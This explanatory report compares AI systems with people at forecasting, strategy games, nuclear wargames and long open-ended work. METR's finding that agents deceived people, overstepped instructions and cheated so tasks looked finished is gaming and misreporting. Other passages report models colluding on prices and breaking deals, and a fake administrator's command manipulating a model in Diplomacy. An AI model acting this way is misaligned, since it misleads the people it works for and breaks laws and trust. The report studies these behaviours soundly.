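In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 events. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros and chooses for their records on the site, forecast 99 of the same events. Metaculus took several precautions:

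- Bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.
- The Pros had three days for each question and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes, so neither side could gain much from later news.
- Metaculus chose the ten bots for the AI team by their results on the other 198 questions, so that it didn't pick bots that had merely been lucky on the 99.

It then compared the two teams' combined forecasts. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability it gave the actual outcome and the probability the Pros gave it. If the Pros gave the outcome 80% and the bots gave it 65%, the bots score about -21. If both gave it the same probability, the bots score 0.

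| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | -11.3 | -21.8 to -0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | -8.9 | -18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | -17.7 | -28.3 to -7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | -20.0 | -28.6 to -11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | -1.3 | -4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | -0.3 | roughly -7 to 6 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the Pros led the bots by 0.26 points in the summer, with a p-value of 0.935. The interval in the table is derived from these figures. Bots might therefore be several points better or worse than the Pros, but the wide gap of 2025 is gone. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would overtake the Pros by mid-2027.

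Pros still do better than bots as individuals. In summer, four of the ten beat every bot, down from nine in spring. But the spring Pros could read one another's forecasts and comments, so their individual scores partly reflect the group's work. The Pros outscored the bot team on 64% of the spring questions but finished only slightly ahead, because the bots tended to win by larger margins when they won. The bots were better on questions with numerical answers and worse on the others, though the samples were small.

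AI systems also came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the summer Metaculus Cup, an open competition that ended in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup's entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, so this is weaker evidence than the contest with the Pros. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

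These systems do more than ask a chatbot a question. The best bot in the spring tournament ran several kinds of web research at once and combined many forecasts. The best bot using Metaculus's standard prompt, which ran on GPT-5.1, finished 18th. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 blog post based on conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, puts ordinary models about six months behind the specialised systems.

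AI may have caught up with people at forecasting without matching their judgment. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen argues that AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, but that judgment matters less in forecasting than it seems to. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. An AI system can do a week of research in half an hour, and Preseen's has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

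### What accurate forecasts leave out

Forecasters usually answer questions that someone else has written, such as whether a company's rival will match a price cut. An excellent forecaster can give the probability without ever suggesting that the company buy the rival's main supplier instead. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says the most advanced models can now pose their own questions about the future, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. That should help a strategist notice risks, but it is different from inventing a plan.

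Even with a forecast, people have to decide what to aim for. If sanctions have a 20% chance of ending a war, a government still has to decide whether that chance is worth the hardship the sanctions would cause.

Brier scores hardly measure skill at predicting rare events. If the true chance of a war is 1%, a forecaster who says 0% will have an average score only 0.0001 worse than one who says 1%. Even a long record would barely distinguish them, though the difference would matter a great deal to a defence ministry. AI's main advantage, working out how often similar events have happened, also helps least when there are no similar cases.

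Progress in AI is an example of this difficulty. Astral Codex Ten reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. AI has since solved one of these seven mathematics problems, each of which has a $1 million prize. One unlikely event proves little alone, but forecasters have underestimated AI year after year. Telling a model to assume that AI will advance quickly apparently doesn't help, because the model raises all its estimates without working out what would follow.

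The tests also provide little evidence about long-term forecasting, since the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people are still better over longer periods, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have checked this properly.

For strategy, the most serious gap is in predicting the effects of your own actions. A related skill is *conditional forecasting*, which means estimating the probability of one event if another happens. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the post thought models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters.

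A strategist can draw the wrong conclusion from even a perfect conditional forecast. Suppose you and a rival both run airlines, and there is a 50% chance of a recession. Each airline has an 80% chance of cutting fares in a recession and a 10% chance otherwise, and neither reacts to the other. The rival will cut fares 45% of the time overall, but 72% of the time when you do, because your cut is evidence of a recession. A manager who thought the cut caused this increase would be wrong. The same distinction between evidence and effect separates evidential from causal decision theory.

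One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each situation. For example, separate forecasts might show that a rival has an 80% chance of cutting fares in a recession and a 10% chance otherwise, whether or not you cut yours. Real decisions involve many such background conditions, and ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person to forecast but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already tries something like this, according to Astral Codex Ten, but no study has shown how well it works.

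Nobody can replay a real decision to check a forecast of its effects, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. People and governments are harder to predict than a game, but the experiment could show how much less accurate models are at predicting the effects of a decision than at predicting events.

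## Diplomacy, competitive games and simulated crises

In Allen and McDonald's battery simulation, foreign competition arrived at a set time whatever the player did. Real rivals respond, so a general or a negotiator has to work out what the other side will do and what the other side expects of them. Researchers test models on this with board games, card games and simulated military crises. In 2022, an AI system built for the board game Diplomacy did much better than the people it played. The general models of 2025 and 2026 have mostly played one another or other software, so we know much less about how well they would do against skilled people.

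### Reasoning about an opponent's reasoning

Suppose an army can attack along the coast or through the hills, and the defender can guard only one route. This table gives the attacker's chance of success.

| Attacker's route | Defender guards the coast | Defender guards the hills |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 20% | 80% |
| Hills | 60% | 20% |

An attack succeeds 80% of the time on an unguarded coast and 60% in unguarded hills, so the coast looks like the better route. A defender who expects the attacker to think this way will guard the coast. An attacker who expects the coast to be guarded will go through the hills, and a defender who expects an attack through the hills will guard them, which makes the coast the better route again.

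Each side can solve this by choosing its route at random, with the right probabilities. If the attacker chooses the coast 40% of the time, the attack succeeds 44% of the time whichever route the defender guards. If the defender guards the coast 60% of the time, the attacker can't do better than 44%. Game theorists call this pair of strategies an *equilibrium* because neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

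Playing the equilibrium protects you from a clever opponent but doesn't exploit a weak one. If the defender always guards the coast, an attacker who notices can always go through the hills and succeed 60% of the time. Software called a *solver* can calculate or closely approximate equilibria in games like poker. Noticing a particular opponent's habits is a different skill, and it matters more when several players can form alliances.

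### How Cicero played Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territories called supply centres on a map of Europe. Each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. Units can support other players' units, so players need allies, but agreements are not binding.

Meta's Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, described in 2022, joined a planning system to a language model. The researchers trained the language model on messages from 40,408 games between people. On its own, such a model can write a plausible message that has nothing to do with a good move, so Cicero planned first and talked second:

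1. The planner predicted every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chose the orders that would do best against those predictions, and picked the orders it wanted the other player in the conversation to give.
3. The language model wrote a message to fit both sets of orders, such as a request for support in exchange for help elsewhere.
4. Filters removed messages that were nonsense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.

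Cicero repeated this whenever it sent or received a message.

The hard part was predicting what people would do. Cicero's planner combined how people had played in past games with how much a player would gain from each action. Imitating past games alone would have missed cases where a player had an unusually good reason to break a promise, and assuming that everyone plays the best move would have misjudged people, who often don't. At each step of its calculation, the planner gave each action a probability proportional to τ × e^(Q/λ), where τ is how likely the action would be in human games and Q is how much the player would gain from it. The larger λ is, the closer the prediction stays to human habits.

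Suppose that, based on human games, your ally has a 20% chance of breaking a promise. Keeping it is worth 0.3 to the ally and breaking it is worth 0.4. With λ at 1, the predicted chance of betrayal is about 22%, close to the human rate. With λ at 0.1, it rises to about 40%.

One of the team's earlier programs, trained only by playing against itself, was better than any human at two-player versions of Diplomacy in which players couldn't talk. But it did badly in games with several people, because its style of play didn't match what human allies expected.

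Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league and scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The seven players' scores in each game add up to 100%, so the average score is about 14%. Cicero finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second of the 19 who had played at least five games.

Cicero played in a league of online players, not a world championship, and negotiation lasted only five minutes a turn. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure helped Cicero succeed despite occasional mistakes in its messages. Cicero also didn't consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. In a 2024 analysis, Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that it won mainly through better strategy, not better communication. Its success therefore mainly shows what a planner built for one game can do, and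 is only weak evidence of how well a language model reasons about rivals by itself.

### General models at the same board

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on the full game, including negotiation, without special training. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open-weight model. Larger models scored higher on average, with OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 at the top. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, although the prompt listed every legal move. A person who had learned the rules would rarely make so many errors.

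The prompt had a large effect on how well the models played. Small models tended to leave their units where they were, so the researchers wrote increasingly aggressive prompts, one of which told the model that nearly every order to stay put wasted a turn. With the most aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France, up from three. A low score in a game like this may therefore reflect a poor prompt as well as poor strategy.

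No people took part in the study, and models have weaknesses that people don't. In one experiment, a small model playing Turkey had to win over powers that considered it an enemy, all played by another small model. Lies and apologies worked better than reasoned argument. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey, which a human player would presumably have dismissed, succeeded about as often as the best of these tactics and improved relations more than twice as much.

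Other tests have also used software as the opponent. *DipLLM* (2025) gave a language model extra training on Diplomacy and compared it with Cicero and other programs in the version without negotiation. In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), none of 16 models won or drew a chess game against a solver. Those models are now old, and the result doesn't show how far behind people they were, because strong human players would also lose to a good chess program nearly every time.

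### Poker, and a final against professionals

Google and the data science site Kaggle run Game Arena, a public set of contests in which models play chess, poker and Werewolf, where some players secretly work against the rest. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that models playing Werewolf detected mismatches between players' votes and their public claims, and used these to win over teammates. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led every ranking. The rankings compare models with one another, so the best model could still be a weak player by human standards.

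Specialised poker software has been better than professionals for years. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat elite players at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. General-purpose models are much weaker. In late 2025, nine chatbots played one another for five days. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that OpenAI's o3 won by being the most consistent, and that most of the models had trouble with bluffing and basic maths.

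*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) measures models mainly against traditional poker algorithms rather than professional players, and the models lost. The researchers found three recurring problems: the models relied on rules of thumb, misunderstood facts about the game, and often explained one action and then took another. They then trained a model to call a poker solver. That model lost only three to five chips on average against strong poker programs and won about 60 against weaker ones. This is a good result for tool use, but no such solver exists for problems like trade disputes.

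In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) had poker experts write a library of rules. For each decision, ordinary software used the relevant rules to narrow the options to sensible ones, and the model chose among them. Neither the rules nor the model played well alone. Together, and partly because of the experts' knowledge, they competed with programs that had taken millions of hours of computing to build.

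In June 2026, dev.fun (2026), a company that runs competitions between AI agents, announced a poker tournament whose best entrants would face the professionals Tom Dwan and Daniel Cates. The match may have taken place, but no result seems to be available. One evening of poker would reveal little about which side plays better. Suppose the better player wins an average of 5 units per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 units per 100 hands. That player would be ahead only about 56% of the time after 1,000 hands, and about 94% of the time after 100,000. Some entrants could also use solvers, so a win for the AI agents might show only that solvers are good at poker, which we already knew.

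### Security experts and models in the same crisis

In a *wargame* used in military planning, players take the roles of officials in an invented crisis and decide what to do, and the organisers study their choices. Unlike the games above, a wargame of this kind often has no winner.

The most useful comparison with experts is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played the same wargame as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The game was set in 2026, with an American carrier group facing many Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. First, the players recommended how the American forces should respond and how far they should rely on a new AI weapon. Then they learned that the weapon had misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia, and had to respond to China's reaction. The two stages had 21 possible actions in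 total.

The people and the models never played each other. A single model wrote out a whole team's discussion, with invented players whose backgrounds resembled those of the real players, and then gave the team's decisions. It did this for 80 games in each version of the setup.

| Model | Actions (out of 21) chosen about as often as by the human teams |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 16 |
| GPT-4 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 9 |

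"About as often" means only that the difference wasn't statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a significance test could easily miss a difference of up to about 18 percentage points, so the models may have differed from the experts on more actions than the table shows.

The weakest model matched the experts on the most actions, but it was more confrontational than the other two and more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Adding the president's priorities to its briefing made it fire more often, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. It may have given more weight to the first priority, protecting American lives.

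The simulated teams also lacked realistic disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues describe the discussions as having a "farcical harmony", and telling the model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. Newer models are much better at playing a character, so this weakness may have gone. But *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) points out that there have been few systematic comparisons with people since. It compares models' decisions with people's in simulations designed for training, and records both whether a model chose the same action and how severe its choice was. Measuring severity is a sensible addition, since choosing sanctions where people chose a protest is a smaller difference than choosing an invasion.

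In another 2024 study, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), five models each controlled all eight imaginary countries in a simulated 14-day crisis. All five escalated unpredictably, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and none reduced the level of conflict over the course of a simulation. The study had no human group, so it can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

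### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known study of recent models also has no human comparison group. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

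Each turn had three phases. A model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move, and finally announced an action and secretly chose its real one. The two could differ, so the model could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

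This table gives wins and losses, leaving out the games in which a model played itself.

| Model | No deadline | Deadline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range of escalation, where nuclear weapons came into play, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned that they could exploit this, but it became far more aggressive when there was a deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a full nuclear strike and won. Claude had noticed GPT-5.2's habit but hadn't considered whether GPT-5.2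 would keep to it when it was about to lose.

The striking reversal in GPT-5.2's results is based on only 12 games. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would happen about 6% of the time. Payne also notes that deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios could have caused the change.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule caused the other two by escalating extreme choices that GPT-5.2 had made. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing badly. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

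Leaders have not used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but that record is not a fair comparison for the models, because nobody dies in a simulation and human players in the same game might use them too. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, notes that strategists rely on games because there have been no nuclear wars between states to study. We would have to put people in Payne's simulation to know how different the models are. One older piece of evidence does suggest a difference. When the American military tried replacing human players with computer models in earlier decades, nuclear use went up, according to a history that Lamparth and colleagues cite.

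Some of the models' apparent character also came from their assigned roles. Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it used its unpredictability as a tactic, but the briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. One of the quotations he uses to illustrate Gemini's approach also comes from a game that Claude played against itself. Some scenarios included a warning that the models' opportunity might not come again, which encourages boldness.

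League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows why models escalate and that researchers should find out. The prompt's wording and chance may both play a part. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), earlier researchers found that rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

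Payne didn't use the strongest models available, as Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out, and Claude Sonnet 4 was already nine months old. A stronger model might well have predicted its opponents better, but it is harder to guess whether it would have made a concession.

### Playing well, arguing well and choosing as experts would

These studies test three different things, and a model can be good at one and poor at another, though people often treat the studies as evidence of a single ability called strategic reasoning.

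*Playing well* means winning against capable opponents under the rules. The poker program Pluribus did this but could not explain its bets. Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, came closer to combining play with conversation, but its planner chose the moves and its language model mostly put them into words.

*Arguing strategically in words* means giving good reasons for a move. The models in Payne's study did this impressively, discussing credibility, reputation and how their rivals saw them in about 780,000 words of reasoning. Payne compares Claude's analysis to graduate-level work, but this is his own opinion, not a blind expert rating. Good reasoning did not always lead to good moves. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 recognised that Claude took restraint for weakness, but stayed restrained and lost. The poker experiments showed the same gap between explanation and action.

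Lamparth and colleagues measured how closely models' choices in a wargame matched those of human experts. They designed the wargame to have no best action, so agreement with the experts shows resemblance rather than skill. The experts also disagreed with one another, so a model that always picked their most popular choice would not reproduce the variety in their decisions.

Whether a model should act like people or make good decisions depends on what it is for. To stand in for a foreign government in an exercise, it has to behave as that government would, mistakes included. The National Security Institute at George Mason University tested this in November 2025, when defence attachés from NATO countries played through an Arctic crisis against an adversary run by AI. According to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the aim was to find out whether an off-the-shelf system could act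 like a believable state, not to see who would win. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model can imitate people's decisions in a wargame well enough, because people are too odd. This objection has much less force against a model used for advice, which needs to be right more than it needs to be typical.

### What fixed rules leave out

Unlike a government in a crisis, the players of a game have a list of legal moves and a score, and they can play it thousands of times. A secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey helped end the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and somebody had to think of that option and find a way to offer it privately. Payne's simulation included concessions, but only ones he had written in advance.

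A fixed score can also reward the wrong outcome. Every game between two models in Payne's tournament ended with a winner, so a settlement that left both countries safe would still have counted as a defeat for one of them. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted all 40 turns, and one side slowly lost territory. Neither went beyond nuclear posturing, but the rules still counted the game as a defeat for one side. Most governments would prefer that outcome to the game Claude played against itself, which reached nuclear use on the fourth turn.

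Open-ended wargames have no fixed list of moves, so someone has to decide what happens after each one. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that if a model does this, its writing determines both what a country attempts and whether the attempt succeeds. A war could then break out only because the model described a patrol as an attack. He argues that no such game should influence real policy without a safety case that outsiders can check, and that for now open-ended wargames are useful mainly for finding failures in models that advise on decisions. *Shall We Play a Game?* is more optimistic about ability, arguing that AI is quickly approaching human experts at strategic planning, but it also calls for more safety research before AI influences large decisions.

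Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* presents games as good tests of planning and reasoning over many moves, in a benchmark that can keep adding new challenges. Opponents also improve, so such a test stays difficult for longer than a list of questions. Duffy and colleagues add that a model can't win at Diplomacy by memorising answers, since every game is different. Defenders of game tests don't usually claim that winning at a game such as poker qualifies a model to conduct foreign policy.

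The best argument for using games is that researchers can replay them. As in the Freeciv experiments, they can return to one moment, change one thing and see what follows, which historians cannot do with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Duffy and colleagues replayed single phases of Diplomacy between 30 and 120 times, using about an eightieth of the computing that full games would have needed. Replaying makes games good for discovering why a model makes a particular choice, even when they are poor evidence that the choice would be wise in the real world.

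Payne's defence is similar. He writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that simulations could explore thousands of crises once researchers know where the models reason like people. Finding that out requires people to play the same games. His code is public, so someone could give the same scenarios to a few dozen diplomats and officers, and have other experts judge the decisions without knowing who made them.

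## Judgement in long, open-ended work

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, each player chose from 30 listed options. A shopkeeper, a research director or a policy adviser has no such list, and often has to work out what the problem is before trying to solve it. Models are clearly worse at this kind of work than at tasks where success can be checked quickly. They have improved at running small shops and at suggesting the next step in a research project, but people at the leading AI companies still decide what to work on.

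### Where progress is cheap to check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026. Its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They studied the models as *agents*, which work through many steps on their own, running software and reacting to the results.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. These included rewriting an existing program, finding security holes and making code run faster. Agents were much weaker on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or a good model of an adversary.

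The researchers drew on six benchmarks, what the companies told them about their own use of agents, and public information about how AI performs in practice. They also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

Agents' strengths are easier to measure. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents have completed versions of this task that would take a person weeks. The evidence of weak judgement is thinner because it comes from eight very different challenges, which are too few to give a reliable success rate.

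Easy checking helps so much because it lets an agent try repeatedly and keep an attempt that works. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If a test shows which attempts work, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance of finding a solution. Without any way to tell good attempts from bad ones, the agent has to pick one blindly, and its chance is still 20%. A new business plan or research programme is closer to the second case, because testing it may take months and cost a lot of money.

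Agents can also hide a failure. METR found that on hard tasks they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Some runs on long tasks looked successful only because the agent had cheated. An employer who can't easily check the result would probably miss this.

METR's best-known measure, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a human, provides little evidence about judgement. Like most benchmarks, it uses tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. It has also become hard to apply to the best models, because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the set.

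### METR's later assessment

METR returned to the subject in the autumn, spending 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

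This makes the February and March findings more outdated than their dates suggest. If judgement has improved as quickly as benchmark scores, the nine months since then have brought about as much progress as a year and a half at the earlier pace. But the benchmarks mostly don't measure judgement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI", 2026) reports METR's warning that its index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may overstate the real improvement.

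The estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative.

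In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's speedup is not the same as the company's. This figure and the lower one could still both be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, all the work together would go about twice as fast. Deciding what to try next may be a large part of the remaining work, but so may waiting for experiments to run.

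The assessment doesn't overturn the earlier finding on judgement. Researchers at Anthropic used their models mainly as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the assessment concluded, among other things, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

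### Running a shop

Running a small shop is a modest test of judgement, but it involves many connected decisions, and mistakes made in one month can use up the money needed in the next. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run an automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month.

The model, nicknamed Claudius, lost money. Anthropic later recalled that mischievous employees had talked it into selling them products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Claudius also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer, but selling the cubes at a loss was the worse mistake for a business. Each discount might have seemed reasonable as a favour to one customer, but a shopkeeper has to notice when customers are asking for discounts as a game.

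For the second phase, Anthropic upgraded the model and gave it better tools, and the shop became profitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that people could still manipulate it and that it ran into legal problems. Since the model and the tools changed together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement. For example, a tool that displays what an item cost would prevent some bad discounts without improving the model's judgement.

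Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of other vending machines, and by August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, while Andon Labs will place orders and refill the machines for a fee. The machines had sold just over $14,000 of goods, or about $2,000 each. Sales don't measure profit, so these figures show that the agents kept the machines going but not that they ran them well.

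None of these shops seems to have had a human manager working under the same conditions. That matters because the customers were unusual. Staff at an AI company may enjoy tricking an AI shopkeeper more than a human one, and may also buy things from it out of curiosity.

### A simulated year of vending

Simulations let researchers compare models under equal conditions. In Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, a model manages a vending machine for a simulated year and tries to end it with as much money as possible. Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Each model's score is its average final balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

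In long, open-ended work, models can do badly by making mistakes that a cautious person would avoid. GPT-5.1 paid in advance for goods from suppliers who turned out to be scammers, according to dvmblog's *evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026). It also paid far too much for basic items such as cans of soda. Models have become better at staying coherent over long runs, so their remaining weaknesses are more often in analysis and bargaining.

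Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, or $206 a day for 302 days and no profit for the other two months or so. The strategy is to find the products with the best returns, bargain hard with suppliers and keep the right amount in stock. Epoch AI concludes that even the top models earn only a small fraction of what a skilled person could.

This conclusion relies on a calculation, not on results from human players. Someone who designs a simulation knows which products sell and what the suppliers will accept, while a person playing it for the first time would have to learn this and would probably make expensive mistakes. The $63,000 figure shows that the models leave a lot of money unclaimed, but not how many experienced shopkeepers would beat them.

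In August 2026, Andon Labs reported results from a version in which models compete. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran rival machines on a busy San Francisco street and could exchange emails under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This is less than a fifth of $63,000, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the three rivals share the same customers.

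The models soon began to coordinate their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Breaking an agreement like this is common in Diplomacy, but a real shop that agreed a minimum price with its competitors would break the law in many countries. A final bank balance doesn't measure whether a manager recognises when to reject a profitable idea.

### Picking the next step in research

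Research is harder to score than shopkeeping, but Anthropic has tested one small part of it. Its researchers collected real work sessions in which a person had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude each session up to that point and asked for the next step. Claude Opus 4.5 chose a better step than the person had in 51% of cases. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 64%, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* dates the two results to November 2025 and April 2026.

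The improvement in five months is impressive, but the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The test includes only moments when the human choice was poor. Suppose two equally good researchers each choose well 80% of the time, independently of each other. If we look only at the moments when the first chose badly, the second will have done better 80% of the time. In practice that figure would be lower, because some decisions are hard for everyone. A fairer comparison would show the same sessions to a second researcher.

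Like Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, the test starts from a problem someone else chose. Anthropic cautions that Claude hasn't yet shown the taste to choose the most important research problems.

### How much research the models lead

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure as a way for the public to track how much of the work AI is doing.

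The estimate uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL5 would also require AI to identify the problem and decide what needs doing. Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

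IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work") reports that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate copy of Claude then assigned the level, rating over 90% of the work at AL3 or higher.

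The 26% figure therefore comes from a model judging how much of the work a model does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The bias could go either way, but Claude Opus 4.5 was generous when it judged its own counterexamples to definitions, and similar generosity here would raise the figure.

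The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months probably also looks more sudden than the underlying change. Many tasks may have been just below AL4 in February. If so, a moderate improvement in the models would have raised them all to AL4.

The word "leads" is misleading for readers interested in judgement. If a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has stalled, and Claude investigates, fixes the fault and reports back, Claude counts as having led the task, even though the researcher decided that the run was worth saving. Only AL5 covers the choice of problem, and the share at that level was zero.

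OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar measurement with shorter tasks. It estimates that from March to October the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. The 25% figure doesn't fit well with METR's finding, because programmers can test such code. Perhaps the tests are slow, or many faults appear only under heavy use.

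### Google DeepMind's 88%

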